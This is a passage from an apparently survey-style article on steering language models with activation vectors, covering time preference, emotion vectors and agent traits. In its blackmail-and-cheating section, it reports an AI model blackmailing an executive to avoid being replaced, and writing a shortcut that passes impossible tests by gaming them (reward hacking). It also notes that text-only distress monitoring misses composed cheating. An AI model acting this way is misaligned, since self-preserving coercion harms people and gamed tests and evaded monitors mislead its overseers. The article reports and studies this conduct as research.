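The instruction to be impatient had a larger effect than the vector, and combining them had the largest. Making the model more patient was much harder. Even together, the instruction to be patient and the patience vector lowered the probability only from 0.49 to 0.41. The patience vector was more useful for countering an instruction to be impatient, whose effect it almost completely removed. Panickssery and colleagues report only one vector strength in each direction here, so a stronger vector might have matched the instruction.

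Prompts can also backfire. Rios-Sialer and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer as a long-term heroin user, a group that discounts delayed rewards about twice as steeply as other people ($100 in a year is worth about $10 to them). When it reasoned before answering, the model chose to wait in 22 of 27 questions. It even chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately, saying this might help with impulse control.

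### Reading a preference and changing it

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for where a model forms its time preference. They used a 36-layer version of Qwen3-4B that answers without a separate reasoning stage. In one example, they offered it $20,000 in six months or $500,000 in ten years. It chose the $500,000, but chose the $20,000 when they added a sentence setting an eight-month deadline.

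They then ran the prompt without the deadline and, at one layer, replaced the model's activations with those from the run with the deadline. This technique is called activation patching. Its effect is

recovery = (patched − without) / (with − without)

where each term is the logit for the $20,000 minus the logit for the $500,000. If this difference is −4 without the deadline, 6 with it and 1 after patching, recovery is 0.5. In their example, recovery rose from about 0.1 at layer 20 to about 1 at layer 24. Combining this with other methods and more prompts, they placed the preference in layers 17 to 35. One of the most important components was the attention step at layer 24, which moves information between tokens.

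To find where the preference was easiest to read, they trained a classifier at each layer to distinguish long-term answers from short-term ones. The classifier at layer 26 was the most accurate, at 99.2%. But a vector built from layer 26 worked best when they added it at layers 19 to 22.

The score for each setting was the average log-probability per token of the long-term answer minus that of the short-term answer, over 20 questions. The unsteered score was 0.17. At a steering strength of 50, it rose to 1.39 at layer 22 but only to 0.87 at layer 25. The gain of 1.22 at layer 22 multiplies the relative odds of the long-term answer by e^1.22, or about 3.4, raising them from roughly 1.2:1 to 4:1. These odds compare average token probabilities, so they do not measure how often the steered model would choose the patient option.

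The patching example suggests why layer 26 is better for reading than for steering. Between layers 20 and 24, the model seems to turn the deadline into a choice. A vector added at layer 22 can still influence this process, while a classifier at layer 26 can read its result. Part of the difference may come from the size of the activations. In Mráz and Shenk's larger model, the average activation length grew from 202 at layer 24 to 355 at layer 48, so the same vector made a smaller relative change in later layers. But gradual growth would not easily explain a sharp drop in the effect of steering after layer 22.

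A classifier can also be accurate when the vector is nearly useless. Rios-Sialer and colleagues first recorded activations at a token that was the same in every prompt. Their best classifier reached about 93% accuracy, but they describe the resulting vector as essentially noise. Recording at the last token of each answer fixed the problem and made the vector more than ten times as long.

They also tested the vector on 13 open questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 rating each response from −10 for short-term thinking to 10 for long-term thinking. At layer 22, a strength of 50 raised the average rating by 2.2, and −50 lowered it by 4.0. At layer 26, the changes were only 1.0 and −0.1. Nobody checked these ratings against human judgments. Pilot runs at a strength of 60 produced incoherent text, so the best setting was close to the strength at which the model stopped writing coherently.

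### Choosing a reward that comes too late

A model that always picks the later reward may look patient when it has failed to understand the question. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested for this by asking 30 models which investment would bring the greatest benefit by a given deadline. One option paid $20,000 in six months, and the other paid $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so no discount rate k can justify choosing the ten-year option.

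The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year option. "Qwen3-4B Instruct" is the version that Rios-Sialer and colleagues steered.

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B Instruct | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 3% | 0% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| None | 99% | 96% | 88% | 94% |

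About half the time, Qwen3-4B Instruct chose an option that could not pay out by the deadline. With deadlines of one to five years, it almost always picked whichever option came first rather than weighing two close alternatives, and it chose the same option in both orders at most 6% of the time. Without a deadline, it chose the same option in both orders 92% of the time, so its preference for the ten-year option there did not come from the order.

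The results without a deadline are another reason to doubt the questionnaire. Qwen3-4B's questionnaire answers implied a k of 0.0025, which makes $20,000 in six months worth about $13,700 today and $100,000 in ten years worth about $9,900. The model should therefore have taken the $20,000, but it chose the $100,000 in 97% of cases, so no single k explains both sets of answers.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models passed by using a crude rule of choosing the short-term option for any deadline below ten years. But a model that understood the task would also switch at exactly ten years, because the larger payment arrives then. The smaller Claude models provide better evidence of a crude rule, because they began to follow the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years, when both payments arrive in time and the later one is far larger.

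The researchers ran this test only on unsteered models. Repeating it at several steering strengths would help show what the vector does. A vector for patience should change choices when there is no deadline, but it should not make a competent model choose a payment that arrives too late. If it did, the vector would be making the model favour distant rewards regardless of whether they were useful.

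### Patience, abstraction or urgency?

Patience may not be the only explanation for the vector's effects, because the training answers differ in more than time horizon. In one of Mráz and Shenk's questions, a system has failed. The short-term answer is to contain the damage before it spreads, and the long-term answer is to redesign the architecture so that the failure does not happen again. The first answer is also more urgent and concrete, and the second more abstract and ambitious. Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that their vector may encode this whole difference in style.

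Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained their classifiers on examples without explicit time words. The classifiers then recognised long-term answers containing such words with more than 95% accuracy at the best layer. They are therefore unlikely to have learned only vocabulary, but they may have detected abstraction or urgency, which probably differ between short-term and long-term answers in the same way in both sets.

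Their open-ended results look more like a change of style than of patience. Steering towards the long term produced phrases such as "resilient" and "systemic redesign". Steering towards the short term produced advice to remain calm and deal with urgent matters, but a patient manager can also deal with an emergency first. Mráz and Shenk's money test is better evidence for patience because the effect grew with the delay, although an urgent tone might also push a model towards taking money now.

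Distant outcomes usually also are more abstract, so researchers could separate the two features by writing some answers that are concrete but distant, such as booking a venue for a date five years away, and others that are abstract but immediate, such as protecting public trust today. The vector should favour the venue if it carries time horizon and public trust if it carries abstraction.

Finding a vector that makes a model more patient would not show that patience has a single direction. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions when they came from different types of prompt, yet worked about equally well. The layers that Rios-Sialer and colleagues identified are also not specific to time preference. In layers 19 to 31, they could also detect with about 95% accuracy whether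 a chain of reasoning contained errors.

The two 2026 studies don't independently confirm each other. Justin Shenk is an author of both, and Avigya Paudel, an author of the study on the smaller model, helped prepare the data for the other. Both studies steered Qwen3 models that answered without a separate reasoning stage. Reasoning greatly changed Qwen3's choices on the questionnaire, so the results may not carry over to agents that reason at length before acting.

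### Saying "later" and staying with a task

A language model can recommend $200 next year over $100 now without having to wait, but an agent on a long task has to keep making the patient choice. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of this, modelled on the experiment in which children could eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, the agent can either take a reward of 1 and stop, or keep waiting for a reward of 2 at the end.

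Small differences at each step add up. An agent that has a 90% chance of waiting at each of 20 steps reaches the end about 12% of the time. At 97% per step it reaches the end 54% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. A vector that barely changed the answer to a single question could therefore make a large difference over a long task. An agent that nearly always says it would wait could also still give up before the end of most long tasks.

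Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, studied models' repeated choices in a simulated job search, where a worker can accept an offer or hold out for a better one. For example, a worker might be offered $50,000 or $100,000 each year with equal probability, earn nothing in a year when they decline, and keep an accepted job forever. Declining $50,000 is then worthwhile only if the worker's yearly discount factor is above 2/3, so the decision reveals something about their patience. The researchers found that some models' decisions did not fit any consistent preference, and that steering the models worked less consistently here than in simpler games about dividing money.

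Willingness to wait also differs from willingness to work. When Taira and colleagues stimulated serotonin neurons in mice, the mice waited longer for food but did not press a lever for longer. A language model might show a similar split if the task is unappealing. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose, and they picked the short version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. A vector that makes a model recommend a ten-year investment might not stop it from choosing the shorter of two dull tasks.

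## Do emotion-like states inside a model change its decisions across tasks?

Fear can make a person walk faster, check the lock twice and turn down a bet they might otherwise have taken. Emotion is a close everyday analogue of neuromodulation because one broad state changes many decisions without specifying any of them. Language models also represent emotions internally, and adding the vectors for those emotions while a model runs can change its choices in unrelated tasks. Some of these changes are large, but they differ between models, and a vector named after an emotion can have effects that have little to do with that emotion.

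Emotion's effects on decisions vary even in people. Psychologists have found that fear tends to make people cautious, while anger makes them more willing to take risks. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that linked fear to fewer risky decisions, but also a recent large experiment in which emotions unrelated to the choice did not significantly change risk preferences.

The evidence from models concerns what these states do and does not settle whether a model feels anything. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour modelled on how people act under an emotion, and stress that it does not imply subjective experience. In a commentary on the paper, Stanford's Luo Lab calls it debatable whether the computations behind these states in models can teach us about those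 in brains.

### 171 emotions from short stories

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, including "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each one, 12 on each of 100 topics. They fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activations over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

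The vector for an emotion is the average activation for its stories minus the average across all the emotions. Subtracting cancels out whatever the stories have in common, such as having a main character. The researchers also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user tells the model how much Tylenol they have taken for back pain, and only the number in the prompt changes. As the dose rises from safe to life-threatening, activity along the "afraid" vector rises and activity along the "calm" vector falls.

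Two directions account for much of the variance among the 171 vectors. The first runs from fear and panic to joy (26%), and the second roughly tracks intensity (15%). For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first direction correlated with ratings of pleasantness at 0.81, and the second with ratings of intensity at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that a simple model of word meanings would show much the same structure, so the result may not mean that an engineer could control mood with just two numbers.

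The researchers also tested whether the vectors affect preferences. The model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and the researchers ranked the activities by Elo score, the rating system used in chess. They then added an emotion vector at the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would then be chosen 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" vector.

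This test used strong vectors, half the average length of the activations, and applied them only to the words for particular options. The experiment therefore resembles giving one option a pleasant association more than putting the whole agent in a good mood.

### Blackmail and cheating

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same study, describes two further experiments that steered the model while it handled a difficult situation. In the first, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair.

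An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The released model rarely blackmails anyone in this test.

A moderate amount of anger increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to tell the whole company about the affair and so lose its leverage. Someone who looked only at the blackmail rate could mistake this for an improvement. Reducing activity along the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, which suggests that something like nervousness had been holding the model back.

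The second experiment used programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. In one, the model had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then wrote a shortcut that relied on a mathematical property shared by all the test lists, which passed the tests but would fail on lists without that property. This is reward hacking, or scoring well on the measure of success without doing the task. The "desperate" vector again increased reward hacking, and the "calm" vector reduced it.

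When the researchers subtracted the "calm" vector, the model cheated more and wrote outbursts in capital letters. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating by just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. A supervisor who checked only for signs of distress in the text would miss these cases. Anthropic suggests monitoring the emotion vectors for early warning.

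One vector changed behaviour in two quite different tasks, as a broad control signal should. But in both tasks, the model is under pressure, honest methods are failing, and a forbidden action could solve the problem. The vector may make drastic action more likely only in that kind of situation. Testing it on gambles and delayed rewards, where no option is forbidden, would show whether it also changes risk-taking or patience.

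The results for "calm" are only partly independent support, because the "calm" and "desperate" vectors partly oppose each other. Adding "calm" directly makes the word "desperate" less likely, so subtracting "calm" may be partly the same as adding "desperate".

### A mood or a passing signal?

The emotion vectors found in Claude are more local than neuromodulators, whose effects can outlast whatever triggered them. The vectors track the emotion relevant to the current text, so if Claude writes a story about a character, they temporarily follow that character's emotions. In the programming task, activity along the "desperate" vector rose after each failure and fell once the shortcut passed the tests.

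Earlier context carries over to later text to some extent. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model two messages from a user planning an anniversary party, identical except that the marriage had been going either "really hard" or "really good" lately. In later layers, the activation of the "happy" vector differed between the two messages even on the identical words about the party. The difference was very pronounced just before the model's reply.

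A language model can keep an emotion consistent across a text by looking back at earlier tokens, without holding a lasting emotional state. The researchers found no sign that Claude has such a state in its role as an assistant. An engineer who adds a vector at every token therefore creates a lasting state that the model otherwise seems to lack. The steering experiments show how a lasting mood would affect the model, but not that it normally has one.

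### Fear and unsafe buildings

Zhou tested whether a fear vector would affect a task with no emotional content. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that reads both images and text, rated buildings after earthquakes from photographs. Inspectors use green for safe, yellow for restricted use and red for unsafe. Of the 65 test buildings, 37 were red, 11 yellow and 17 green. Without steering, the model rated only ten buildings red, all correctly, and missed the other 27 red ones.

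Zhou built the vector from photographs of ordinary scenes that people had labelled with emotions, after removing pictures of things like rubble, war or construction sites, since a vector that merely detected rubble would help with damaged buildings. The fear vector was the average activation for frightening or threatening scenes minus the average for neutral ones, at three of the model's 28 layers. Zhou added half of this difference, which is about 7% of the typical length of the activations. Larger amounts made the model much worse at recognising emotions in general.

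With the vector added, the model detected 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings (75.7%, up from 27.0%). But it also called ten of the other 28 buildings unsafe, a mistake it had not made before.

A smoke alarm illustrates the problem. Making it more sensitive catches more fires but also more burnt toast, while a better alarm tells the two apart. Signal detection theory measures these separately, using the hit rate H (the share of unsafe buildings called unsafe) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of other buildings called unsafe). Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. Then

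d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model distinguishes the two groups. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the model needs to answer "unsafe", and is 0 when the cut-off lies midway between the groups. Because z is infinite for rates of 0 and 1, Zhou adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total.

Without steering, the hit rate H is 10.5/38 = 0.276 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.5/29 = 0.017. Their z values are −0.594 and −2.114, so d′ is 1.52 and c is 1.35. With steering, H is 28.5/38 = 0.75 and F is 10.5/29 = 0.362. Their z values are 0.674 and −0.353, so d′ is 1.03 and c is −0.16. The table repeats this calculation for other conditions, using counts worked out from Zhou's results.

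| Condition | Unsafe buildings detected (of 37) | False alarms (of 28) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear vector added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear vector subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
| Random vector added | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| No steering, lower cut-off | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

The fear vector made the model much more likely to answer "unsafe" but no better at distinguishing safe buildings from unsafe ones. A random vector of the same length had a far smaller effect on detection, and a happiness vector at the same strength added only one correct detection. Zhou tested only one random vector at this strength. Five other random vectors, tested at double the strength, raised the detection rate by at most 11 percentage points, compared with 62 for the fear vector.

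It is less clear that the fear vector made the model *worse* at telling buildings apart, because the unsteered model's d′ would also have been 1.03 if it had raised a single false alarm. The result for subtracting fear is even weaker evidence about sensitivity, because the correction for zero counts alone gives a d′ of −0.11 to any model that never answers "unsafe" on this test.

Overall accuracy can hide all this. Steering raised the number of buildings the model correctly classified as red or not red from 38 to 46 out of 65, but more than half of these buildings were unsafe. In a town where only 5% are unsafe, the same detection and false-alarm rates would lower accuracy from about 96% to 65%. Among 1,000 buildings there, the steered model would detect about 24 more unsafe ones and raise about 340 false alarms.

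An engineer could also lower the predicted probability at which a building is called unsafe, without steering the model. Zhou lowered this threshold until the model flagged 38 buildings, the same number it flagged with the fear vector. The model was correct on 25 of them, compared with 28 when steered. Zhou takes this as the practical case for steering, but a difference of three buildings is too small to settle whether steering works better.

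### Did fear change the judgement or the description?

A change in criterion could mean either that the model accepted weaker evidence or that every building looked worse by the same amount, because both would produce the same changes in d′ and c. The risk vectors that Zhu and colleagues derived from gambles left the same ambiguity.

Zhou could partly separate the two because the system works in two stages. The model first writes a description of the damage, then chooses a rating using that description, similar past cases and inspection rules. Steering only the first stage added 17 detections, nearly the whole effect, while steering only the second stage, with the description held fixed, added one.

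The vector mostly worked by changing the descriptions. More severe descriptions alone don't explain its effect, because adding and subtracting fear both raised the average severity described but moved the final ratings in opposite directions. Adding fear also reduced agreement about what the buildings were made of to 27 of 65, which a signal for caution alone should not do.

It is also uncertain whether the "fear" vector represents fear. The frightening scenes presumably also looked dangerous, so the vector may represent a judgement of danger, which would help with building inspection without involving anything like an emotion. Zhou also could not rule out a general effect of negative feeling, because the model stopped working properly at every strength of the sadness vector.

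Zhou found 256 neurons that the model needed to recognise fear in photographs. Switching them off cut its recognition of fear by 12.9 percentage points and barely affected other emotions. But neither switching them off nor doubling their activity much changed how many unsafe buildings the model detected. So finding the parts of a network that recognise an emotion doesn't show what will carry that emotion's effect into another task.

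### Fear, money and coherent choices

*Sparks of Rationality* tested whether emotional steering changes a model's choices in the kinds of decisions that emotions are known to affect in people. It compared steering vectors with prompts that told the model to pretend to feel an emotion. Without emotional steering, Qwen3 4B usually gambled when the average payout was higher than the sure sum, provided it could reason before answering. Prompting it to be afraid almost stopped it from gambling, even when the prompt asked for only mild fear.

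The fear vector had a more gradual effect. The researchers fitted a utility function, x^ρ, which describes how much the model values a sum of money x. At ρ = 1 the model is indifferent to risk, and lower values mean it is more cautious. As they increased the vector's strength, ρ fell smoothly from about 0.95 to 0.8. At ρ = 0.95, the model values a 50% chance of winning about $104 the same as a sure $50. At ρ = 0.8, the prize has to be about $119.

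Steering with fear vectors also made the model more sensitive to losses. Without steering, it would risk losing $10 on a coin flip if it could win about $10. With stronger steering, the possible win had to approach $15. But at the highest strengths, the model's choices began to depend less on how good the gamble was, so the signal can adjust loss sensitivity only within a limited range.

Emotional steering shifts the model's preferences and also makes them somewhat less coherent. The researchers checked the model's choices against four axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Steering with either prompts or vectors modestly lowered the share of choices that satisfied the axioms, and stronger steering lowered it more.

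Some individual answers were irrational. Under a fear prompt, Qwen3 4B chose to save one life for certain over an option that would save either three or five. Caution can't justify this choice, because even the worst outcome of the other option saves two more lives.

Vectors caused a different kind of failure. Qwen3 8B, steered with a fear vector, was asked to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. It wrote that it was shaking, lost track of whether it was supposed to pick the better or the worse option, and kept repeating the same reasoning before choosing the $100. Someone who saw only the answer might call the model impatient. The vector's strength was 100, within the range that had worked best for this model.

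Effects also varied between models:

- **Ambiguity.** The models chose between an urn with known odds and one with unknown odds. A sadness vector weakened the preference for known odds in Qwen3 4B and Olmo 3 7B, as sadness does in people, but Qwen3 8B behaved erratically.
- **Risk.** Vectors usually had more gradual effects than prompts, but in the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B, prompts sometimes separated the emotions more cleanly.
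- **Blame.** Anger vectors tended to make models assign more blame when they reasoned first. Without reasoning, the effect weakened, vanished or reversed in some models.
- **Welfare.** Anger makes people less generous towards welfare recipients, but it often made models more generous. The researchers suspect that their "anger" partly captures moral outrage or compassion.

Results were among the most consistent in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Sadness and disgust made most models reject unfair offers more often, as they do in people. The researchers suggest this may be because descriptions of the game and its results are common in training text. If so, the models may be reproducing descriptions of how emotional people behave. The vectors would still be usable as control signals, but their effects would be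 least predictable in situations that psychologists have not written about.

### Is steering a form of artificial neuromodulation?

In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied six states that concern how a model approaches a task, including how capable it takes itself to be, how risky the situation seems and how much effort to spend. They argue that these states resemble the effects of the neuromodulator serotonin because they regulate how the model thinks without carrying the content of the task. They call activation steering "a form of artificial neuromodulation".

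To find a direction for each state, the researchers gave models the same question with two different introductions. For capability, one introduction called the model an experienced mathematical expert, and the other called it a small model that often makes mistakes. They trained a classifier on the model's activations to predict which introduction it had been given. They then added the classifier's direction to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model answered new questions.

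If this worked like neuromodulation, adding a direction should at least push behaviour the same way in different models. The table shows the difference in behaviour scores between adding and subtracting each of three of the directions. A positive number means the model's behaviour changed as intended. For effort, the intended change was towards shorter, more direct answers.

| Model | Capability | Perceived risk | Effort |
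|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.29 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| Qwen3 30B | −0.14 | −0.12 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.44 | 0.49 | 1.13 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.07 | −0.07 | −0.63 |

The capability direction made Qwen3 14B seem more confident and Qwen3 235B seem less confident. Across all six states and five models, only 15 of the 30 effects were positive. Li and colleagues also added all six directions at once and report that five of the six states moved as intended in the 30B model. Across all five models, however, only 16 of the 30 effects were as intended, about the number expected by chance.

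Their most striking result is that Qwen3 14B solved 44% of maths problems when steered towards high capability, compared with 25% when steered towards low capability. The test had only 16 questions, so the scores were seven and four correct answers. The unsteered model got six right. In the 30B model, steering towards high capability lowered the number of correct answers from 14 to 13.

The vectors may have been too weak to have a reliable effect. Each had a length of 1, whereas Mráz and Shenk used lengths of up to 128 to change time preferences in Qwen3 32B. These lengths are not directly comparable, because activations can be shorter in the early layers that Li and colleagues often steered. Testing random vectors of the same length would have shown how much of the variation was noise.

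The behaviour scores also mostly measure style. An answer counts as more confident if it has more headings and mathematical notation, and as more aware of risk if it is longer and contains phrases such as "note that". A model could therefore score higher on perceived risk without turning down any gambles.

Reading the states worked much better than changing them. In the two largest Qwen3 models, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. They also worked fairly well on a different set of questions, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of general internal states. But both sets of questions had the same introductions, so the classifiers may only have been detecting the wording.

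The effort direction in Qwen3 30B best supports the comparison with neuromodulators. Adding it cut the average answer from 686 words to 491, while correct answers rose from 13 to 14 out of 16. Changing how much a model writes without harming its answers is a useful form of control, but the corresponding direction in Llama 4 Scout had the opposite effect on its brevity score.

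## Does one control signal change one disposition, and does the effect carry over to new contexts?

Control signals in language model agents usually change more than the disposition they are named after. In the most direct test so far, vectors for five different traits all mainly changed whether the agent asked its user for help. Steering often still works with new prompts, languages and tools, but the right strength can change and the side effects tend to get worse.

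### Five vectors with one main effect

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Jia Qing Yap ran this test on Qwen 3.5-35B for five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference to the user.

To build the vectors, Yap wrote 1,520 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair meant to bring out a trait strongly and the other meant to suppress it. A sparse autoencoder turned the model's activations at the last token into 16,384 features. A regression then gave each feature a weight, so that the weighted sum came close to 1 for prompts meant to bring out the trait and close to 0 for prompts meant to suppress it.

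Each feature has its own direction in the residual stream, and the steering vector is the weighted sum of these directions. Suppose there are two features, with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) and weights 2 and −1. The steering vector is then 2(1, 1) − (1, −1) = (1, 3).

The agent then worked through 50 scenarios in areas such as coding and research. It could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user questions. Yap tested it without steering and under 35 steering conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs. Without steering, 78% of the agent's tool calls were questions to the user, and in 38% of scenarios it called no tool.

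The table shows the effect of each vector at strength 2, measured as the difference from the unsteered agent in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

| Measure | Autonomy vector | Tool-use vector | Persistence vector | Risk vector | Deference vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.68 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.52 |
| Tool use | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Persistence | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.52 | −0.49 | 0.19 |
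| Risk | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Deference | −0.94 | −0.68 | −1.29 | −1.29 | −0.52 |

Every vector raised autonomy and lowered deference. If each vector controlled only its own trait, the large numbers would lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The autonomy vector had the effect its name suggests, cutting questions to the user from 1.04 per scenario to 0.12 and raising other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. But it also raised the risk measure more than the risk vector did.

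Two vectors had the opposite of their intended effect. Turning up the persistence vector made the agent stop after fewer turns, and turning up the deference vector made it consult the user less.

Yap concludes that the model has one main "agency axis", which runs from asking the user to acting alone. But a run counts as autonomous if the agent never asks the user, so an agent that does nothing gets a perfect autonomy score. The persistence and risk vectors mostly stopped the agent from calling tools, which probably explains why they have the largest effects on autonomy.

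### Do the measures overlap, or the vectors?

All five measures come from the same record of what the agent did, so they may change together regardless of what the vectors do. Yap concedes this for autonomy and deference, which are the same yes-or-no measure reversed, but argues that the tool-use and risk measures come from independent counts and show the same pattern.

This reply is only partly convincing, because the risk measure is the share of tool calls that run code or write files. An agent that asks one question and runs one program scores 50%, but it would score 100% if it ran the same program without asking, even though it did nothing riskier. Yap acknowledges that richer measures might reveal differences that these five miss.

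The vectors did lead to different kinds of action. With the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, which the unsteered agent never did. With the tool-use vector at strength 3, 88% were web searches. An operator who checked only whether the agent had become more independent would miss that it had also started running code. Similarly, doctors who prescribed dopamine drugs for movement disorders were slow to notice that the drugs could cause compulsive gambling.

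Yap's vectors hardly overlap. No pair has a cosine similarity above 0.086, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Yap infers that several different disturbances can push the model into the same behaviour.

But two vectors with a low cosine can still share a component. Suppose each is the sum of the same component of length 1 and a different component of length 4, with all three components at right angles. Their cosine is 1/17, or about 0.06, but both push the model equally far in the shared direction. The components that differ may have very little effect. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), adding a random vector at right angles to a steering vector changed its effect by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average. A shared component could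 explain some of Yap's results, though not the similar effects of the tool-use and risk vectors, whose cosine is slightly negative.

Yap also did not test random vectors of the same length, so some of the shared effect, especially the loss of tool calls, may be what any large disturbance would do to this model.

*PERSONA* (2026) reports cleaner results for personality, finding that each vector reliably changed its intended trait and that traits could be changed independently. A language model scored written answers in that study, so the results don't show what an agent would do. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that vectors for very similar traits can still interfere with each other, and recommends testing pairs of vectors instead of relying on their cosine similarity.

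### Predicting a trait without changing it

Yap's most instructive failure is the risk vector, which mostly made the agent do less, whereas the tool-use vector made it do more. Both regressions used the same layer and autoencoder, and each explained about 80% of the variation between its two kinds of prompt (R² of 0.795 for risk and 0.792 for tool use). In the risk condition that Yap singles out, the agent called no tool in 70% of scenarios.

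Yap argues that the risk direction correlates with bold or cautious behaviour without causing it. Even the correlation is uncertain, because the regression learned to identify which prompt the model had read rather than what the model did next. The direction may therefore reflect the wording of the prompts.

*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a study of the Big Five personality traits in which linear directions were also good at detecting personality but weaker at changing it.

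### When to steer, and how strongly

A language model first reads the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then writes its answer one token at a time. Yap applied the autonomy vector at different stages. At strength 2, applying it throughout raised the number of tool calls other than questions by 1.01 standard deviations, and applying it only during prefill raised the number by 0.61. Applying it only during writing had an effect of 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

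Yap concludes that the model decides whether to ask or act while it reads. This might be specific to that model, since three quarters of its layers carry a running summary of the text instead of looking back at individual tokens. Yap tested steering only during writing with just one vector, the one for autonomy. If the result holds more widely, a controller that raises caution halfway through an answer, like the alarm in the maze game, would act too late. The controller might have to wait until the agent reads its next tool result.

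The effect of strength also differed between vectors. The next table shows the average number of tool calls per scenario, leaving out questions to the user. The share of scenarios with no tool calls at all is in brackets.

| Strength | Autonomy vector | Tool-use vector | Deference vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 (38%) | 0.30 (38%) | 0.30 (38%) |
| 1 | 0.88 (22%) | 0.72 (52%) | 0.44 (58%) |
| 2 | 2.10 (30%) | 1.48 (58%) | 1.22 (46%) |
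| 3 | 1.92 (36%) | 4.00 (26%) | 0.00 (100%) |
| 5 | 0.00 (100%) | Not tested | Not tested |

Yap describes three kinds of curve:

- Autonomy and deference follow an inverted U. The effect grows up to a point and then collapses.
- Tool use changes abruptly. At strength 2, more scenarios have no tool calls than without steering, and at strength 3 the agent searches the web compulsively. The average of four calls has a d of only 0.39, so the spread must be very wide, and a few runs probably account for most of the searches.
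- Persistence and risk show only suppression. The agent asks the user less as strength rises but does not do anything else instead.

No single strength suits all five vectors. At strength 3, the autonomy vector is near its best, but the deference vector stops the agent from using tools. At strength 5, the autonomy vector also stops all tool calls, yet the agent gets a perfect score on the autonomy measure.

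### A cleaner dial for a narrower choice

Steering can be more specific when it targets a single decision. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that controls whether an agent calls a tool at all. They gave the model a few thousand questions and measured how likely it was to begin its answer with the token that opens a tool call. The steering vector was the average activation for the questions most likely to trigger a call minus the average for those least likely to.

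At strength −2, all five models stopped calling tools. At strength 2, four of them called a tool on every question, and Qwen3 4B did so on 82%, up from 7%. Qwen still chose sensibly between tools, using search for all its calls on factual questions and the calculator for 99% of its calls on arithmetic.

The vector also worked on tools that weren't used to build it. Chen and colleagues built it with search, a calculator and Python, then applied it to six other tools, including email and stock prices. For five of them, it suppressed calls more strongly than a vector built for that tool did.

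With live search, steering raised Qwen's accuracy on obscure factual questions from 29% to 56%, with about 1.1 searches per question. The questions came from the least popular tenth of the dataset, where looking things up is especially useful. On easier questions, steering might just add searches without improving accuracy. High steering strengths also caused tool-call errors. Qwen wrote malformed calls at strength 3, and two other models tried to call tools that did not exist.

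This is a much narrower target than patience or risk-taking, because the model makes the decision at one token. The vector comes from the model's own behaviour, while Yap's vectors come from prompts meant to bring out a trait. Kocielnik and colleagues found that vectors from the model's own choices also worked best for risk.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

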